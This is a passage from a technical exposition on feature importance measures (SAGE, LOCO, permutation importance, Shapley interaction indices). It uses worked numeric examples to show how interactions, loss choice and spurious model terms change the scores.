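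The worked example has coefficients of 4 for $\{1\}$, 1 for $\{2\}$, 4 for $\{2,3\}$ and 9 for $\{1,2,3\}$. The methods turn them into these scores:

| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature models | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| SAGE | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 |
| LOCO | 13 | 14 | 13 | 40 |
| PFI | 26 | 28 | 26 | 80 |

Pure and full effects also require much less computation. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that each takes two payoffs per feature, whereas an exact Shapley value takes the payoff of every subset of features. With 12 features, there are 4,096 subsets.

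### Counting an interaction more than once

The LOCO scores add up to 40 although the model's total predictive power is only 18. Each coefficient enters the sum once for every member of its set:

$$\sum_i \text{full}_i = \sum_T |T|\, m(T).$$

The main effects count once and contribute 5 units. The pairwise interaction counts twice and contributes 8, and the three-way interaction counts three times and contributes 27.

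Each LOCO score is correct on its own. Removing either $X_1$ or $X_3$ lowers the model's performance by 13 units. These losses overlap because removing either feature destroys the same three-way interaction, so adding the scores counts that interaction more than once. This can greatly overstate the features' joint contribution. For example, the scores for $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 14 and 13, which sum to 27, but removing both features lowers performance by only 14 units, the same as removing $X_2$ alone, because $X_3$ contributes nothing without $X_2$.

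Some charts rescale the bars to add up to 100 per cent, which hides the multiple counting but does not undo it. The three-way interaction supplies half of the model's predictive power, yet it makes up 27 of the 40 units in the LOCO scores, or about two thirds. The more features an interaction involves, the more it dominates such a chart.

Multiple counting can also change the ranking. The single-feature models and SAGE rank $X_1$ first, but LOCO ranks $X_2$ first. The three-way interaction doesn't affect their order, since any one method adds the same amount to both features for it. Without that interaction, $X_1$ has 4 units from its main effect, and $X_2$ has 1 unit plus some part of the $\{2,3\}$ interaction. SAGE counts half of the $\{2,3\}$ interaction, which brings $X_2$ to 3 units, while LOCO counts all of it, which brings $X_2$ to 5. $X_2$ ranks above $X_1$ when a method credits it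 with more than three quarters of this interaction.

Negative coefficients also count more than once. If two columns are identical, LOCO subtracts their full overlap from each column's score, so both score zero however informative they are.

### Why shuffling doubles the score

LOCO and PFI are both meant to measure how well the model performs without a feature, but in PFI the model still receives a value for that feature, usually a wrong one.

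Write $X_{-i}$ for all the features except $X_i$, and let $X_i'$ be the value that the shuffle puts in place of $X_i$. It has the same distribution as $X_i$ but comes from another row, so it is independent of everything else in its new row. If the features are independent and the model is exact, the loss before shuffling is zero. The loss afterwards is

$$\text{PFI}_i = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X_i, X_{-i}) - f(X_i', X_{-i}))^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-i})\big].$$

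With the other features fixed, the correct prediction and the shuffled one are two independent draws from the same distribution. The average squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance. LOCO instead compares the correct prediction with the mean of that distribution, so it contains the variance only once:

$$\text{LOCO}_i = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_{-i}])^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-i})\big].$$

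This last quantity is the total index from the previous section. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) describes it as the variance expected to remain in the outcome when every feature except one is fixed.

The doubling can be seen with $X_3$, which enters the worked example through the terms $2X_2X_3 + 3X_1X_2X_3$. A model without $X_3$ omits these terms, so its squared error is $(2 + 3X_1)^2$, which is 25 or 1 with equal probability and averages 13. Shuffling leaves $X_3$ unchanged in half of the rows, where the error stays at zero. In the other half, it reverses the sign of $X_3$ and therefore of both terms. The error in those rows is twice as large as if the terms were missing, so the squared error is four times as large, 52 on average. The mean over all rows is 26.

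Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, credit Gregorutti (2015) with showing that, for independent features, permutation importance is twice the explained variance that the model loses without the feature. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, derive the same identity for multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat a data analysis under every combination of defensible decisions. In that setting, the features are the decisions and the target is the result of the analysis, so there is no noise.

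The identity still holds when the target is noisy, as long as the model returns the target's conditional mean, because the noise then adds the same amount to the loss before and after shuffling. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* proves that for such a model conditional permutation importance is twice LOCO even when features are correlated. The argument above still applies because, once the other features are fixed, the real value and its replacement are again independent draws from the same distribution.

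The same theorem covers a compromise between shuffling and averaging, in which the analyst draws $K$ replacement values for each row and averages the $K$ predictions before computing the loss. The score is then $(1 + 1/K)$ times the full effect. For $X_3$ that is 26 with one draw, 14.3 with ten, and close to 13 with very many. If the analyst instead repeats the shuffle and averages the losses, as is often done to get a steadier estimate, the expected score stays at 26.

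Software packages differ on this point. Bénard and colleagues found three definitions of permutation importance in the code of four popular random forest packages. The Python library scikit-learn shuffles the column for the whole forest and then computes the error, which keeps the factor of two. One option in the R package randomForestSRC shuffles the column separately for each tree and averages the trees' predictions before computing the error. With many trees, this amounts to averaging over many draws, so the score approaches the full effect itself. The R package randomForest divides the score by a standard deviation, which also changes the scale. Fumagalli and colleagues define PFI through the averaged prediction, so their version has no factor of two.

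A constant factor does not change the ranking of features within one PFI chart, but it does matter when comparing PFI scores with LOCO or SAGE scores, or when interpreting PFI scores as shares of explained variance. In the worked example, that interpretation would mean that $X_2$ accounts for 156 per cent of the explained variance.

The factor is specific to squared error. Ewald and colleagues consider a perfect model of XOR under cross-entropy. The model gives probability 1 to the class that occurs, so its loss is 0. After one bit is shuffled, it gives probability 1 to the wrong class half of the time. The cross-entropy of such a prediction is infinite, so the PFI of each bit is infinite too. A model refitted without the bit would give each class probability one half, so the full effect of removing the bit is only a rise in loss from 0 to $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

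The identity also holds only if the model has learned the interactions. In a small example by Rewolinski and colleagues, two yes-or-no decisions affect a model's accuracy only jointly and a third acts alone. An exact model would give PFI scores of 0.00125, 0.00125 and 0.0008. A random forest with default settings gave about 0.0005, 0.0005 and 0.0007, which ranks the third decision first. The ranking changed because trees trained without some of the combinations predicted the overall mean.

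### A high score without an association

Ewald and colleagues prove that a high PFI does not imply that the feature is associated with the target, and they give two counterexamples.

In one example, $X_1$ and $Y$ are independent with variance 1, $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$, and the model predicts $X_1 - X_2$. Before shuffling, the two features cancel, so the prediction is always 0, which is the best possible guess and has a loss of 1. Shuffling $X_1$ stops the cancellation and raises the loss to 3. $X_1$ therefore receives a score of 2, although it is independent of $Y$.

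This can happen even when features are independent, as XOR shows. Neither bit is associated with the target by itself, yet shuffling either one ruins the predictions. Under squared error, each bit has a LOCO score of 1/4 and a PFI of 1/2. The model needs both bits, so these scores are not an artefact like the one produced by the copied column.

A non-zero PFI implies that a feature is associated with the target if the feature is independent of the other features *given the target*. XOR violates this condition because the target and one bit together determine the other bit.

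Researchers disagree about what PFI reveals. Ewald and colleagues relate it to a feature's association with the target by itself, and conclude that it is unsuitable for finding out whether the feature adds information to the others. By contrast, *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* shows that, for an optimal model and under standard assumptions, PFI is zero exactly when the feature adds no information beyond the rest. One of these assumptions is that no feature is an exact function of the others, which excludes the copied column. The arithmetic above supports this second view for independent features, since PFI is then twice the increase in loss from removing the feature.

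A low score does not always mean that a feature has no association with the outcome, either. In the worked example, $X_3$ has a single-feature score of 0 but is not independent of $Y$, which can equal 8 only when $X_3 = +1$ and 6 only when $X_3 = -1$. The score is 0 because the mean of $Y$ is 0 in both cases, and a feature can reduce expected squared error only by improving the prediction of that mean. Ewald and colleagues show that with cross-entropy and an optimal model, a single-feature score of zero does mean independence.

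### The bicycle rentals again

Under squared error, with independent features and optimal models, PFI is twice LOCO, so the two methods rank the features identically, however strong the interactions are. If the rankings differ in practice, the cause must be something other than interactions, such as correlated features, an imperfect model or sampling noise.

In Ewald and colleagues' bicycle rental example, the data have 12 features for each day, including the weather, the season, the weekday and the number of days since the start of 2011. PFI and LOCO both rank temperature, season, humidity and the day count among the top six features, but in a different order.

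Many of these features contain overlapping information. For example, the day count determines the month, and the month is a good predictor of the temperature. When the data scientist refits the forest without one of these features, the others can partly replace it, so LOCO measures only what the feature adds to the rest. When she shuffles a column instead, the forest is not refitted, so it still uses that column and cannot replace it with the others.

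Ewald and colleagues conclude from the LOCO chart that features such as temperature and season contain information about rentals that the other features lack. A high PFI does not justify that conclusion, because the feature may merely share information with others. Strictly, this reading of LOCO requires the original and refitted models to be optimal, and a forest that explains 90 per cent of the variance may not be close enough to optimal.

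### Which question each score answers

Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor who has measurements of several biomarkers and wants to understand a disease. The doctor may want to know whether a biomarker is informative about the disease by itself, which single-feature scores measure. LOCO shows whether the clinic could stop measuring that biomarker without making its predictions worse. SAGE addresses neither question, but it is the only one of the three whose scores always add up to the model's performance, so it is the right choice for dividing that performance among the biomarkers.

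The distinction has consequences for decisions. Take the outcome $Y = 2X_1 + 3X_2X_3$ from the discussion of feature selection:

| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature models | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| LOCO | 4 | 9 | 9 |

As the previous section showed, SAGE's ranking misleads an analyst who can keep only one of these features. The single-feature scores correctly identify $X_1$ as the one to keep. $X_1$ is also the best choice for an analyst who has to drop one feature, because under LOCO, dropping it increases the loss by 4 units, while dropping either of the others increases it by 9.

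Bénard and colleagues similarly recommend the total index for eliminating features while keeping predictions accurate, and Shapley effects for ranking all the influential features so that experts can study them. The total index is sound for elimination only if the analyst removes one feature at a time and recomputes the scores after each removal, since removing $X_2$ here makes $X_3$ useless.

Reporting both the pure and the full effect is often more informative than reporting either alone, because their difference is the total of the interactions that involve the feature. Rewolinski and colleagues express the comparison as the ratio of the main effect to the total effect. In the first worked example, this ratio is 31 per cent for $X_1$, 7 per cent for $X_2$ and zero for $X_3$.

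They also apply it to 210 ways of analysing one data set on fertility and voting. The choice of how to code the women's relationship status had a ratio of 88 per cent, so it shifted the result in much the same way whatever else the analyst chose. The method for estimating the next menstrual onset had a ratio of 27 per cent, so its influence depended mostly on the other decisions. Fumagalli and colleagues found a starker contrast in a boosted-tree model of California house prices. Median income had almost no pure effect on the variance of the model's output but a strong full effect, largely through interactions with latitude and longitude.

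With three features, the pure effects, the full effects and the total together give the payoff of every subset, so a reader could calculate all the interactions from them. With four or more features, they omit the subsets of intermediate size. The difference between a feature's pure and full effects still measures how much it interacts, but does not identify which features it interacts with.

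## From a decomposed prediction function to a decomposed loss

A functional decomposition of the fitted model has a separate term for each set of features, so it shows which features interact. However, it describes only the predictions, and a large term may make them more or less accurate. With independent features and squared error, a short formula gives each term's contribution to predictive performance, regardless of how well the model fits.

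### The contribution of a single term

Let $g_T$ be the fitted model's term for the set $T$. When features are independent, the restricted model $f_S$ is the constant $g_\varnothing$ plus the terms for all non-empty sets inside $S$. Multiplying out its squared error gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - f_S)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(Y - g_\varnothing)^2] - 2\sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq S} \operatorname{Cov}(Y, g_T) + \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq S} \operatorname{Var}(g_T).$$

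The covariances appear because each term has mean zero. Products of two different terms average to zero, so only the variances remain in the last sum. The first part on the right is the risk of the constant prediction, and subtracting the whole expression from it leaves the predictive power:

$$v_f(S) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq S} \big[\, 2\operatorname{Cov}(Y, g_T) - \operatorname{Var}(g_T) \,\big].$$

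The Möbius coefficients are the only numbers that add up to $v_f(S)$ in this way for every $S$, so

$$m(T) = 2\operatorname{Cov}(Y, g_T) - \operatorname{Var}(g_T).$$

A term's contribution increases with its covariance with the target and decreases with its own variance. As before, SAGE then splits each contribution equally among the features in $T$.

The formula becomes easier to interpret after a comparison with the truth. Let $h_T$ be the corresponding term of the optimal predictor, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$. With independent features, terms for different sets are uncorrelated even if they come from different functions, so the covariance of $g_T$ with $Y$ is its covariance with $h_T$ alone. Completing the square then gives

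$$m(T) = \operatorname{Var}(h_T) - \mathbb{E}\big[(h_T - g_T)^2\big].$$

A term's contribution $m(T)$ is the variance of the true term $g_T$ minus the model's squared error in estimating it. If the model is optimal, the error is zero and $m(T) = \operatorname{Var}(g_T)$, as in the opening section. If the true term is zero, any nonzero fitted term has a negative contribution.

In this setting, therefore, no SAGE value of a fitted model can exceed the corresponding value for the optimal model. The shortfalls add up to the model's excess risk (its risk above the lowest achievable), apart from any error in the overall mean. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen state that, under squared error, a model's SAGE values converge to those of the optimal predictor as the model itself does. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows more generally, under assumptions about the loss, that excess risk dominates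 the error in estimated LOCO and SAGE scores.

### Related formulas in the literature

For an optimal fit, *Asymptotic confidence interval for R2 in multiple linear regression* (2024) gives each term of the functional decomposition its own $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the term explains. These shares add up to the $R^2$ of the whole fit.

For models that are not optimal, the rule is a special case of Hentschel's formula, $2\operatorname{Cov}(y, \hat y_j) - \operatorname{Cov}(\hat y, \hat y_j)$. If the components are the terms of the functional decomposition, they are uncorrelated, so the second covariance is the variance of the component. Using these terms also means that the result doesn't depend on how the analyst writes the model. For example, logical AND has three terms worth 1/16 each, even if it is written as a single product.

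Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *qshap*, derive a similar expression for gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They divide the model's $R^2$ among its features, and the share of feature $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{Q} \sum_{k} \big( 2\,y_k\, A_{kj} - B_{kj} \big),$$

where $Q$ is the total squared variation of the target, $A_{kj}$ is the feature's Shapley share of the prediction for row $k$, and $B_{kj}$ is its Shapley share of the squared prediction. With independent features, averaging over many rows turns the first part into shares of $2\operatorname{Cov}(Y, g_T)$ and the second into shares of $\operatorname{Var}(g_T)$. The result is the SAGE value divided by the variance of the target. Since the method reports one number per feature, its output does not show the separate interactions.

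Ko (2025), in *STRIDE*, scores a single interaction by its effect on performance. The method decomposes a model into terms, deletes one of them from the prediction function and measures how much accuracy changes, a procedure that Ko calls "component surgery". With independent features, this measures $m(T)$ exactly, because deleting $g_T$ from the full model raises the squared error by

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[(Y - f)\,g_T] + \operatorname{Var}(g_T) = 2\operatorname{Cov}(Y, g_T) - \operatorname{Var}(g_T).$$

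In a random forest for California house prices, deleting the strongest pairwise term lowered the test $R^2$ by 0.023, with a standard deviation of 0.0035 over ten runs. Ko concludes that the interaction is a critical part of the model. The drop is a modest 2.3 per cent of the target's variance, but it comes from a single pair, and the other interactions could add up to much more. Some features in these data are correlated, so the match with $m(T)$ is only approximate.

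*iLOCO* (2025) also links a loss-based score to a term of the functional decomposition. It scores a pair of features by comparing the effects of removing each one alone with the effect of removing both.

### A spurious interaction

Suppose that a model of the worked example has learned every true term correctly but also contains the term $2X_1X_3$, which has no counterpart in the outcome. This term is uncorrelated with $Y$ and has a variance of 4, so

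$$m(\{1,3\}) = 2 \cdot 0 - 4 = -4.$$

The model's predictive power falls from 18 to 14. SAGE divides this decrease equally between the two features involved, $X_1$ and $X_3$, so each loses 2 units.

| Score | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, exact model | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 |
| SAGE, model with the spurious term | 5 | 6 | 3 | 14 |
| Shapley effects, model with the spurious term | 9 | 6 | 7 | 22 |
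| PFI, either model | 26 | 28 | 26 | 80 |

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, with independent features, each set's coefficient in the sensitivity game is the variance of its term. The spurious term therefore contributes $+4$ to the Shapley effects, which raises the scores of $X_1$ and $X_3$ by 2 each. This puts $X_2$ last, although it ranks first under SAGE.

Measures of how faithfully a decomposition reproduces a model have the same limitation. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, approximate a complex model with a sum of simple terms and report the share of variance in the model's predictions that the approximation misses. An approximation that left out $2X_1X_3$ would score poorly, missing 4 of the 22 units of variance (18 per cent), even though it would predict the outcome perfectly.

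When features are independent and the loss is squared error, a negative coefficient always indicates an error in the model, but it can easily look like redundancy. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) computes a feature's gain, the reduction in loss when the feature joins a subset, and splits the largest gain into three parts. The unique part is the smallest gain over all subsets, the redundant part is the gain from the feature alone minus the smallest gain, and the synergistic part is the largest gain minus the gain from the feature alone. For expected loss in the exact model, $X_1$ has a unique part of 4, a redundant part of 0 and a synergistic part of 9. In the model with the spurious term, the parts are 0, 4 and 5. The features are independent, so the 4 units of apparent redundancy cannot reflect shared information. They arise because, when $X_1$ joins a model that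 already has $X_3$, the harm from the spurious term cancels the benefit of the main effect and the gain is zero.

The sign of a spurious term's contribution depends on the data used to calculate it. If least squares has fitted a term to noise, the term's covariance with the target in the training data roughly equals its variance, so the term seems to contribute $+\operatorname{Var}(g_T)$. On new data the covariance is zero on average, and the contribution is $-\operatorname{Var}(g_T)$. An analyst looking for spurious interactions should therefore use data the model has not seen.

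### Why shuffling does not detect the spurious term

The PFI scores in the table are the same for both models. To see why, let $X_i'$ again be the shuffled value of feature $i$. With independent features, the shuffled predictions have the same mean and variance as the original ones, and these parts of the squared error cancel when one loss is subtracted from the other. Only the covariance with the target changes, because it loses every term that involves $X_i$:

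$$\text{PFI}_i = 2\operatorname{Cov}\big(Y, f(X)\big) - 2\operatorname{Cov}\big(Y, f(X_i', X_{-i})\big) = 2\sum_{T \ni i} \operatorname{Cov}(Y, g_T).$$

This holds for any fitted model. If the model is optimal, each covariance equals the variance of its term, and PFI is twice the full effect, as the previous section showed. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prove a version for linear models that allows correlated features. In this version, when the features are independent, shuffling a feature raises the loss by twice the feature's coefficient times its covariance with the target.

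The spurious term has no covariance with $Y$, so it adds 4 units to the loss both before and after the shuffle and contributes nothing to PFI. Removing $X_3$ by averaging instead removes the spurious term as well, so the loss rises by only $13 - 4 = 9$ units, less than half of the PFI score.

Averaging several shuffled predictions before computing the loss gives a result in between. With $K$ draws per row, the score is the full effect plus $1/K$ times the variance of all terms that involve the feature. For $X_3$ in the flawed model, this is $9 + 17/K$, or 26 with one draw and 10.7 with ten.

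The order of averaging matters for Shapley-based scores too. Hué, Hurlin and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance*, propose a method called XPER, which uses Shapley values to divide a performance measure among features. To remove features, it draws random values for them, computes the performance of each resulting prediction and then averages. SAGE averages the predictions first. For a linear model with uncorrelated features, Hué and colleagues derive that a feature's contribution to $R^2$ is

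$$\phi_j = \frac{2\,\beta_j \operatorname{Cov}(Y, X_j)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

where $\beta_j$ is its coefficient. This expression has no variance penalty. The argument used for PFI extends it to any model with independent features, where the coefficient of each set is $2\operatorname{Cov}(Y, g_T)$, before division by $\operatorname{Var}(Y)$.

In the worked example, the undivided XPER values are 14, 12 and 10, with or without the spurious term. Their sum, 36, is the difference between the model's performance and a benchmark, the performance the same model would have if the target were independent of the features. The spurious term lowers both by 4 units, so the difference doesn't change. XPER and PFI therefore show which terms vary with the target, but neither lowers a feature's score for the errors it introduces.

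### An interaction of the wrong size

A model may also find a real interaction but underestimate or overestimate it. Suppose that the model learns the three-way term of the worked example as $1.5X_1X_2X_3$ instead of $3X_1X_2X_3$. The fitted term has a variance of 2.25 and a covariance of 4.5 with the target, so its contribution is

$$m(\{1,2,3\}) = 2 \cdot 4.5 - 2.25 = 6.75.$$

If the model learns the interaction at half its true size, it still contributes three quarters of its 9 units, and each feature's SAGE value falls by 0.75. In general, if the model learns it at $c$ times its true size, the interaction contributes $9(2c - c^2)$, has variance $9c^2$ and adds $18c$ to each feature's PFI.

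| Fitted size relative to true size | Contribution to performance | Variance of the term | Amount in each PFI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6.75 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 6.75 | 20.25 | 27 |
| 2 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

A model performs best when its interaction term has the true size, but the variance and PFI keep rising as the term grows. A model that doubles the interaction predicts no better than one that omits it, yet the features involved receive much higher variance-based and PFI scores.

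Underestimation is common because many training methods deliberately shrink effects to avoid fitting noise. A variance-based score then makes the interaction look much less useful than it is. In the half-size case, the score is 2.25 units for a term that provides 6.75.

Variance-based shares are reliable if the model is exact, a fact Rewolinski and colleagues use in their multiverse setting. If a random forest reproduces the result of every combination of decisions, the terms of its decomposition and their variances are the true ones.

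On real data, importance for predictions and importance for performance can differ considerably. Hué and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict defaults on 7,440 car loans, using ten features. The test AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter, was 0.75. Under XPER, the loan amount accounted for about 40 per cent of the improvement over random ranking. Its share of the average absolute SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features without using the target, was 28 per cent. The share of the car's price was more than twice as large under SHAP as under XPER.

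Part of this gap could come from terms whose size the model misestimated, especially since the AUC fell from 0.90 on the training data to 0.75 on the test data. But the formulas for squared error do not apply to AUC, and loan amounts and car prices are probably correlated, so the comparison cannot isolate that cause.

### Mutual information as predictive power

Squared error allows each term to have its own contribution because it multiplies terms at most two at a time, and the products of different terms average to zero. Cross-entropy takes the logarithm of the predicted probability, which does not split into separate parts for the terms. The Möbius coefficients still exist under cross-entropy, but they no longer correspond to the terms of the function.

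Covert and colleagues show that, under cross-entropy and with an optimal model, predictive power is the mutual information between the target and the known features:

$$v(S) = I(Y; X_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the target, which measures its uncertainty, and $H(Y \mid X_S)$ is the average uncertainty that remains when $X_S$ is known. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

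For XOR, both losses lead to the same conclusion. All of the information, one bit, belongs to the pair, so each feature has a SAGE value of half a bit.

The two losses disagree about a simple sum. Let $Y = X_1 + X_2$, where the features are independent fair bits. The function has no interaction, and under squared error each feature contributes 1/4 and the pair adds nothing. The target equals 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. After $X_1$ is known, $Y$ still has two equally likely values, so one bit of uncertainty remains and $v(\{1\}) = 0.5$. The same is true of $X_2$. Both features together determine $Y$, so

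$$m(\{1,2\}) = 1.5 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5 \text{ bits}.$$

A third of the information appears as synergy, although the function is a plain sum. This happens because each feature is hard to infer from the sum when the other is unknown. If $Y = 1$, either feature could be the one equal to 1. Once $X_1$ is known, the ambiguity disappears, and $X_2$ provides a full bit of information about $Y$ instead of half a bit.

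This explanation leads to a general formula. For two independent features, the rules of mutual information give

$$m(\{1,2\}) = I(X_1; X_2 \mid Y),$$

the information that the features carry about each other when the target is known. In the sum, this is one bit when $Y = 1$ and zero otherwise, which averages to 0.5. By contrast, $Y = X_1 + 2X_2$ has a different value for each combination of the bits. The target then reveals both features, neither has anything left to say about the other, and the synergy is zero.

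Cross-entropy also treats the values 0, 1 and 2 as labels, not quantities. The optimal classifier for $Y = X_1 + X_2$ outputs a probability for each value. The probability of a 2 is the logical AND of the two bits, and the probability of a 1 is their XOR. Cross-entropy therefore evaluates functions that contain interactions, even though the mean of $Y$ has none.

### The worked example under another loss

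In the worked example, $Y$ takes only five values: 8, 6, 0, −2 and −4. An analyst could therefore treat it as a class label and use cross-entropy, which would completely change the coefficients even though the data are the same.

| Set $T$ | $m(T)$, squared error | $m(T)$, cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 4 | 0.41 |
| {2} | 1 | 0.66 |
| {3} | 0 | 0.41 |
| {1,2} | 0 | 0.09 |
| {1,3} | 0 | 0.59 |
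| {2,3} | 4 | 0.09 |
| {1,2,3} | 9 | −0.09 |
| Total | 18 | 2.16 |

The largest interaction is now between $X_1$ and $X_3$, although the function has no term for that pair. If $X_1 = -1$ and $X_3 = +1$, the outcome is always −2, whatever the value of $X_2$. This certainty reduces cross-entropy, but adding $X_3$ to a model that has $X_1$ does not reduce squared error. The three-way interaction, which accounts for half of the predictive power under squared error, has a slightly negative coefficient under cross-entropy, even though the features are independent and the model is optimal.

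Switching from squared error to cross-entropy changes the SAGE values from 7, 6 and 5 units to 0.72 bits for each feature. It also changes which pair of features is best to keep. The pair $\{1,3\}$ is the worst of the three under squared error, with 4 units against 5 for the others, but the best under cross-entropy, with 1.41 bits against 1.16.

A feature that affects $Y$ can also have no importance under some losses. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* discusses an example from Ewald and colleagues, in which $Y$ is normally distributed with mean $X_1$ and variance $X_2$, and the two features are independent. The best prediction under squared error is $X_1$, so $X_2$ has no importance, alone or in combination with $X_1$. A loss that evaluates a forecast of the whole distribution would give $X_2$ credit, because $X_2$ determines how uncertain the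 forecast should be.

### Classifiers that are additive in the log-odds

Logistic regression adds up the effects of features on the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an event happens to the probability that it does not. Without product terms, the model has no interactions on this scale, but a loss-based importance score can still include interactions between its features.

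One reason is the conversion from log-odds to probabilities. Suppose an event has a probability of 10 per cent when two features are both absent, and each feature triples the odds. The probability is then 25 per cent with one feature and 50 per cent with both. The first feature adds 15 percentage points and the second adds 25, so the probabilities contain an interaction. If the features are independent and each is present half the time, this interaction accounts for 3 per cent of the predictive power under squared error.

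Langbein and colleagues prove a similar result for survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death. The Cox model adds up feature effects on the logarithm of the hazard, the momentary risk of the event. Converting the model's output to hazards or survival probabilities introduces interactions, even when the features are independent.

Cross-entropy can produce synergy even when both the log-odds and the probabilities are additive. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the log-odds be $(\log 3)(X_1 + X_2)$. The probability of the event is 90 per cent if both features are $+1$, 10 per cent if both are $-1$, and 50 per cent otherwise. These probabilities equal $0.5 + 0.2X_1 + 0.2X_2$, so the model has no interaction on either scale. Each feature alone reduces the expected cross-entropy by 0.119 bits, and both together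 reduce it by 0.266 bits. The synergy is the 0.028 bits by which the joint reduction exceeds the sum of the individual ones, or 11 per cent of the joint reduction.

With two classes, such synergy always occurs when two features are independent and each is informative about the class by itself. Their coefficient under cross-entropy is then positive. It could be zero only if the features were also independent within each class. But both features have different distributions in the two classes, so mixing the classes would then make them dependent, which contradicts the assumption that they are independent overall.

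Under cross-entropy, the coefficient measures how much more information the features provide about the class together than separately. It can be positive for a logistic regression with no product terms, so a positive coefficient is not evidence that a classifier has learned a product of features. An analyst can check for a learned product by decomposing the log-odds instead of the loss.

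## Scores for pairs and larger groups of features

A feature's pure and full effects show how much it interacts, but not with which other features. To find out, an analyst can score pairs of features as well as single ones, using the same payoffs $v(S)$. Methods for scoring pairs start from the same basic quantity but give different scores when an interaction involves more than two features.

### What a pair adds beyond its members

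Suppose that a model already has the features in a set $T$, which does not include $i$ or $j$. Adding both features changes its predictive power by some amount. Subtracting what each feature would have added by itself leaves

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

Fumagalli and colleagues call this the discrete derivative of the pair in the presence of $T$. Given $T$, it is positive if the two features contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions, and negative if their contributions overlap. It equals the sum of the Möbius coefficients $m(L)$ over every set $L$ that contains both features and otherwise only members of $T$.

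The worked example has coefficients of 4 for $\{1\}$, 1 for $\{2\}$, 4 for $\{2,3\}$ and 9 for $\{1,2,3\}$. Each pair has two discrete derivatives, one without the third feature and one with it:

| Pair | Third feature absent | Third feature present |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 0 | 9 |
| {1,3} | 0 | 9 |
| {2,3} | 4 | 13 |

The first column contains the Möbius coefficients of the pairs, and the second adds the three-way term to each. The three-way term counts toward a pair because once $X_3$ is known, $3X_1X_2X_3$ is a known number times the product of two unknown features, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ interact. A method that gives one number per pair must use one column or combine the two.

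### The Shapley interaction index

Grabisch and Roubens proposed an average in 1999, now known as the Shapley interaction index:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq D \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\, \Delta_{ij}(T).$$

The weights come from treating the pair as a single player and letting the resulting $d-1$ players join in random order. With three features, the pair joins before the remaining feature in half of the orders and after it in the other half, so the index is the average of the two columns, which is 8.5 for $\{2,3\}$ and 4.5 for each of the other pairs.

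An equivalent formula shows what happens to larger interactions:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \supseteq \{i,j\}} \frac{m(T)}{|T|-1}.$$

Each pair inside a three-way term receives half of it, so the three pairs together receive 13.5 units from a term worth 9. The pair scores add up to 17.5, and adding the SAGE values of the single features brings the total to 35.5, almost twice the model's predictive power. The index measures how strongly two features interact on average, but it does not divide up the model's performance.

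### Scores that add up to the total

Lundberg and colleagues, who developed the SHAP method for explaining single predictions, fixed the total by subtraction. Their second-order Shapley values keep $I_{ij}$ as the score of each pair and take half of it away from each member:

$$\phi_i^{(2)} = \phi_i - \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j \neq i} I_{ij}.$$

Bordt and von Luxburg later extended the correction to larger groups. The same formulas work for performance if the payoff is $v$. In the worked example, subtracting half of $4.5 + 4.5$ from $X_1$'s SAGE value of 7 leaves 2.5. The other two features end up with $-0.5$ and $-1.5$.

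These negative scores are misleading because the model's predictions are exact and adding $X_2$ or $X_3$ never lowers performance. The scores are negative because the pairs received 4.5 units more than the value of the three-way term, and the correction offsets this excess by subtracting 1.5 units from each single feature's score.

The Shapley-Taylor index, by Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal, avoids this. With a cut-off at pairs, it gives each single feature its pure effect and divides everything else among the pairs. To score a pair, it takes the discrete derivative in the presence of the features that come before both members, and averages this over all orders of the features. $X_1$ comes before both $X_2$ and $X_3$ in a third of the orders, so the pair $\{2,3\}$ scores $\tfrac23 \cdot 4 + \tfrac13 \cdot 13 = 7$. The other pairs score 3 each.

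Faith-Shap, by Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, generalises the least-squares property of SAGE. It finds the scores for single features and pairs whose sums best reproduce $v$ over all subsets. It uses the same weights as before and matches $v$ exactly on the empty and full sets. In the worked example, it gives the same scores as the second-order Shapley values.

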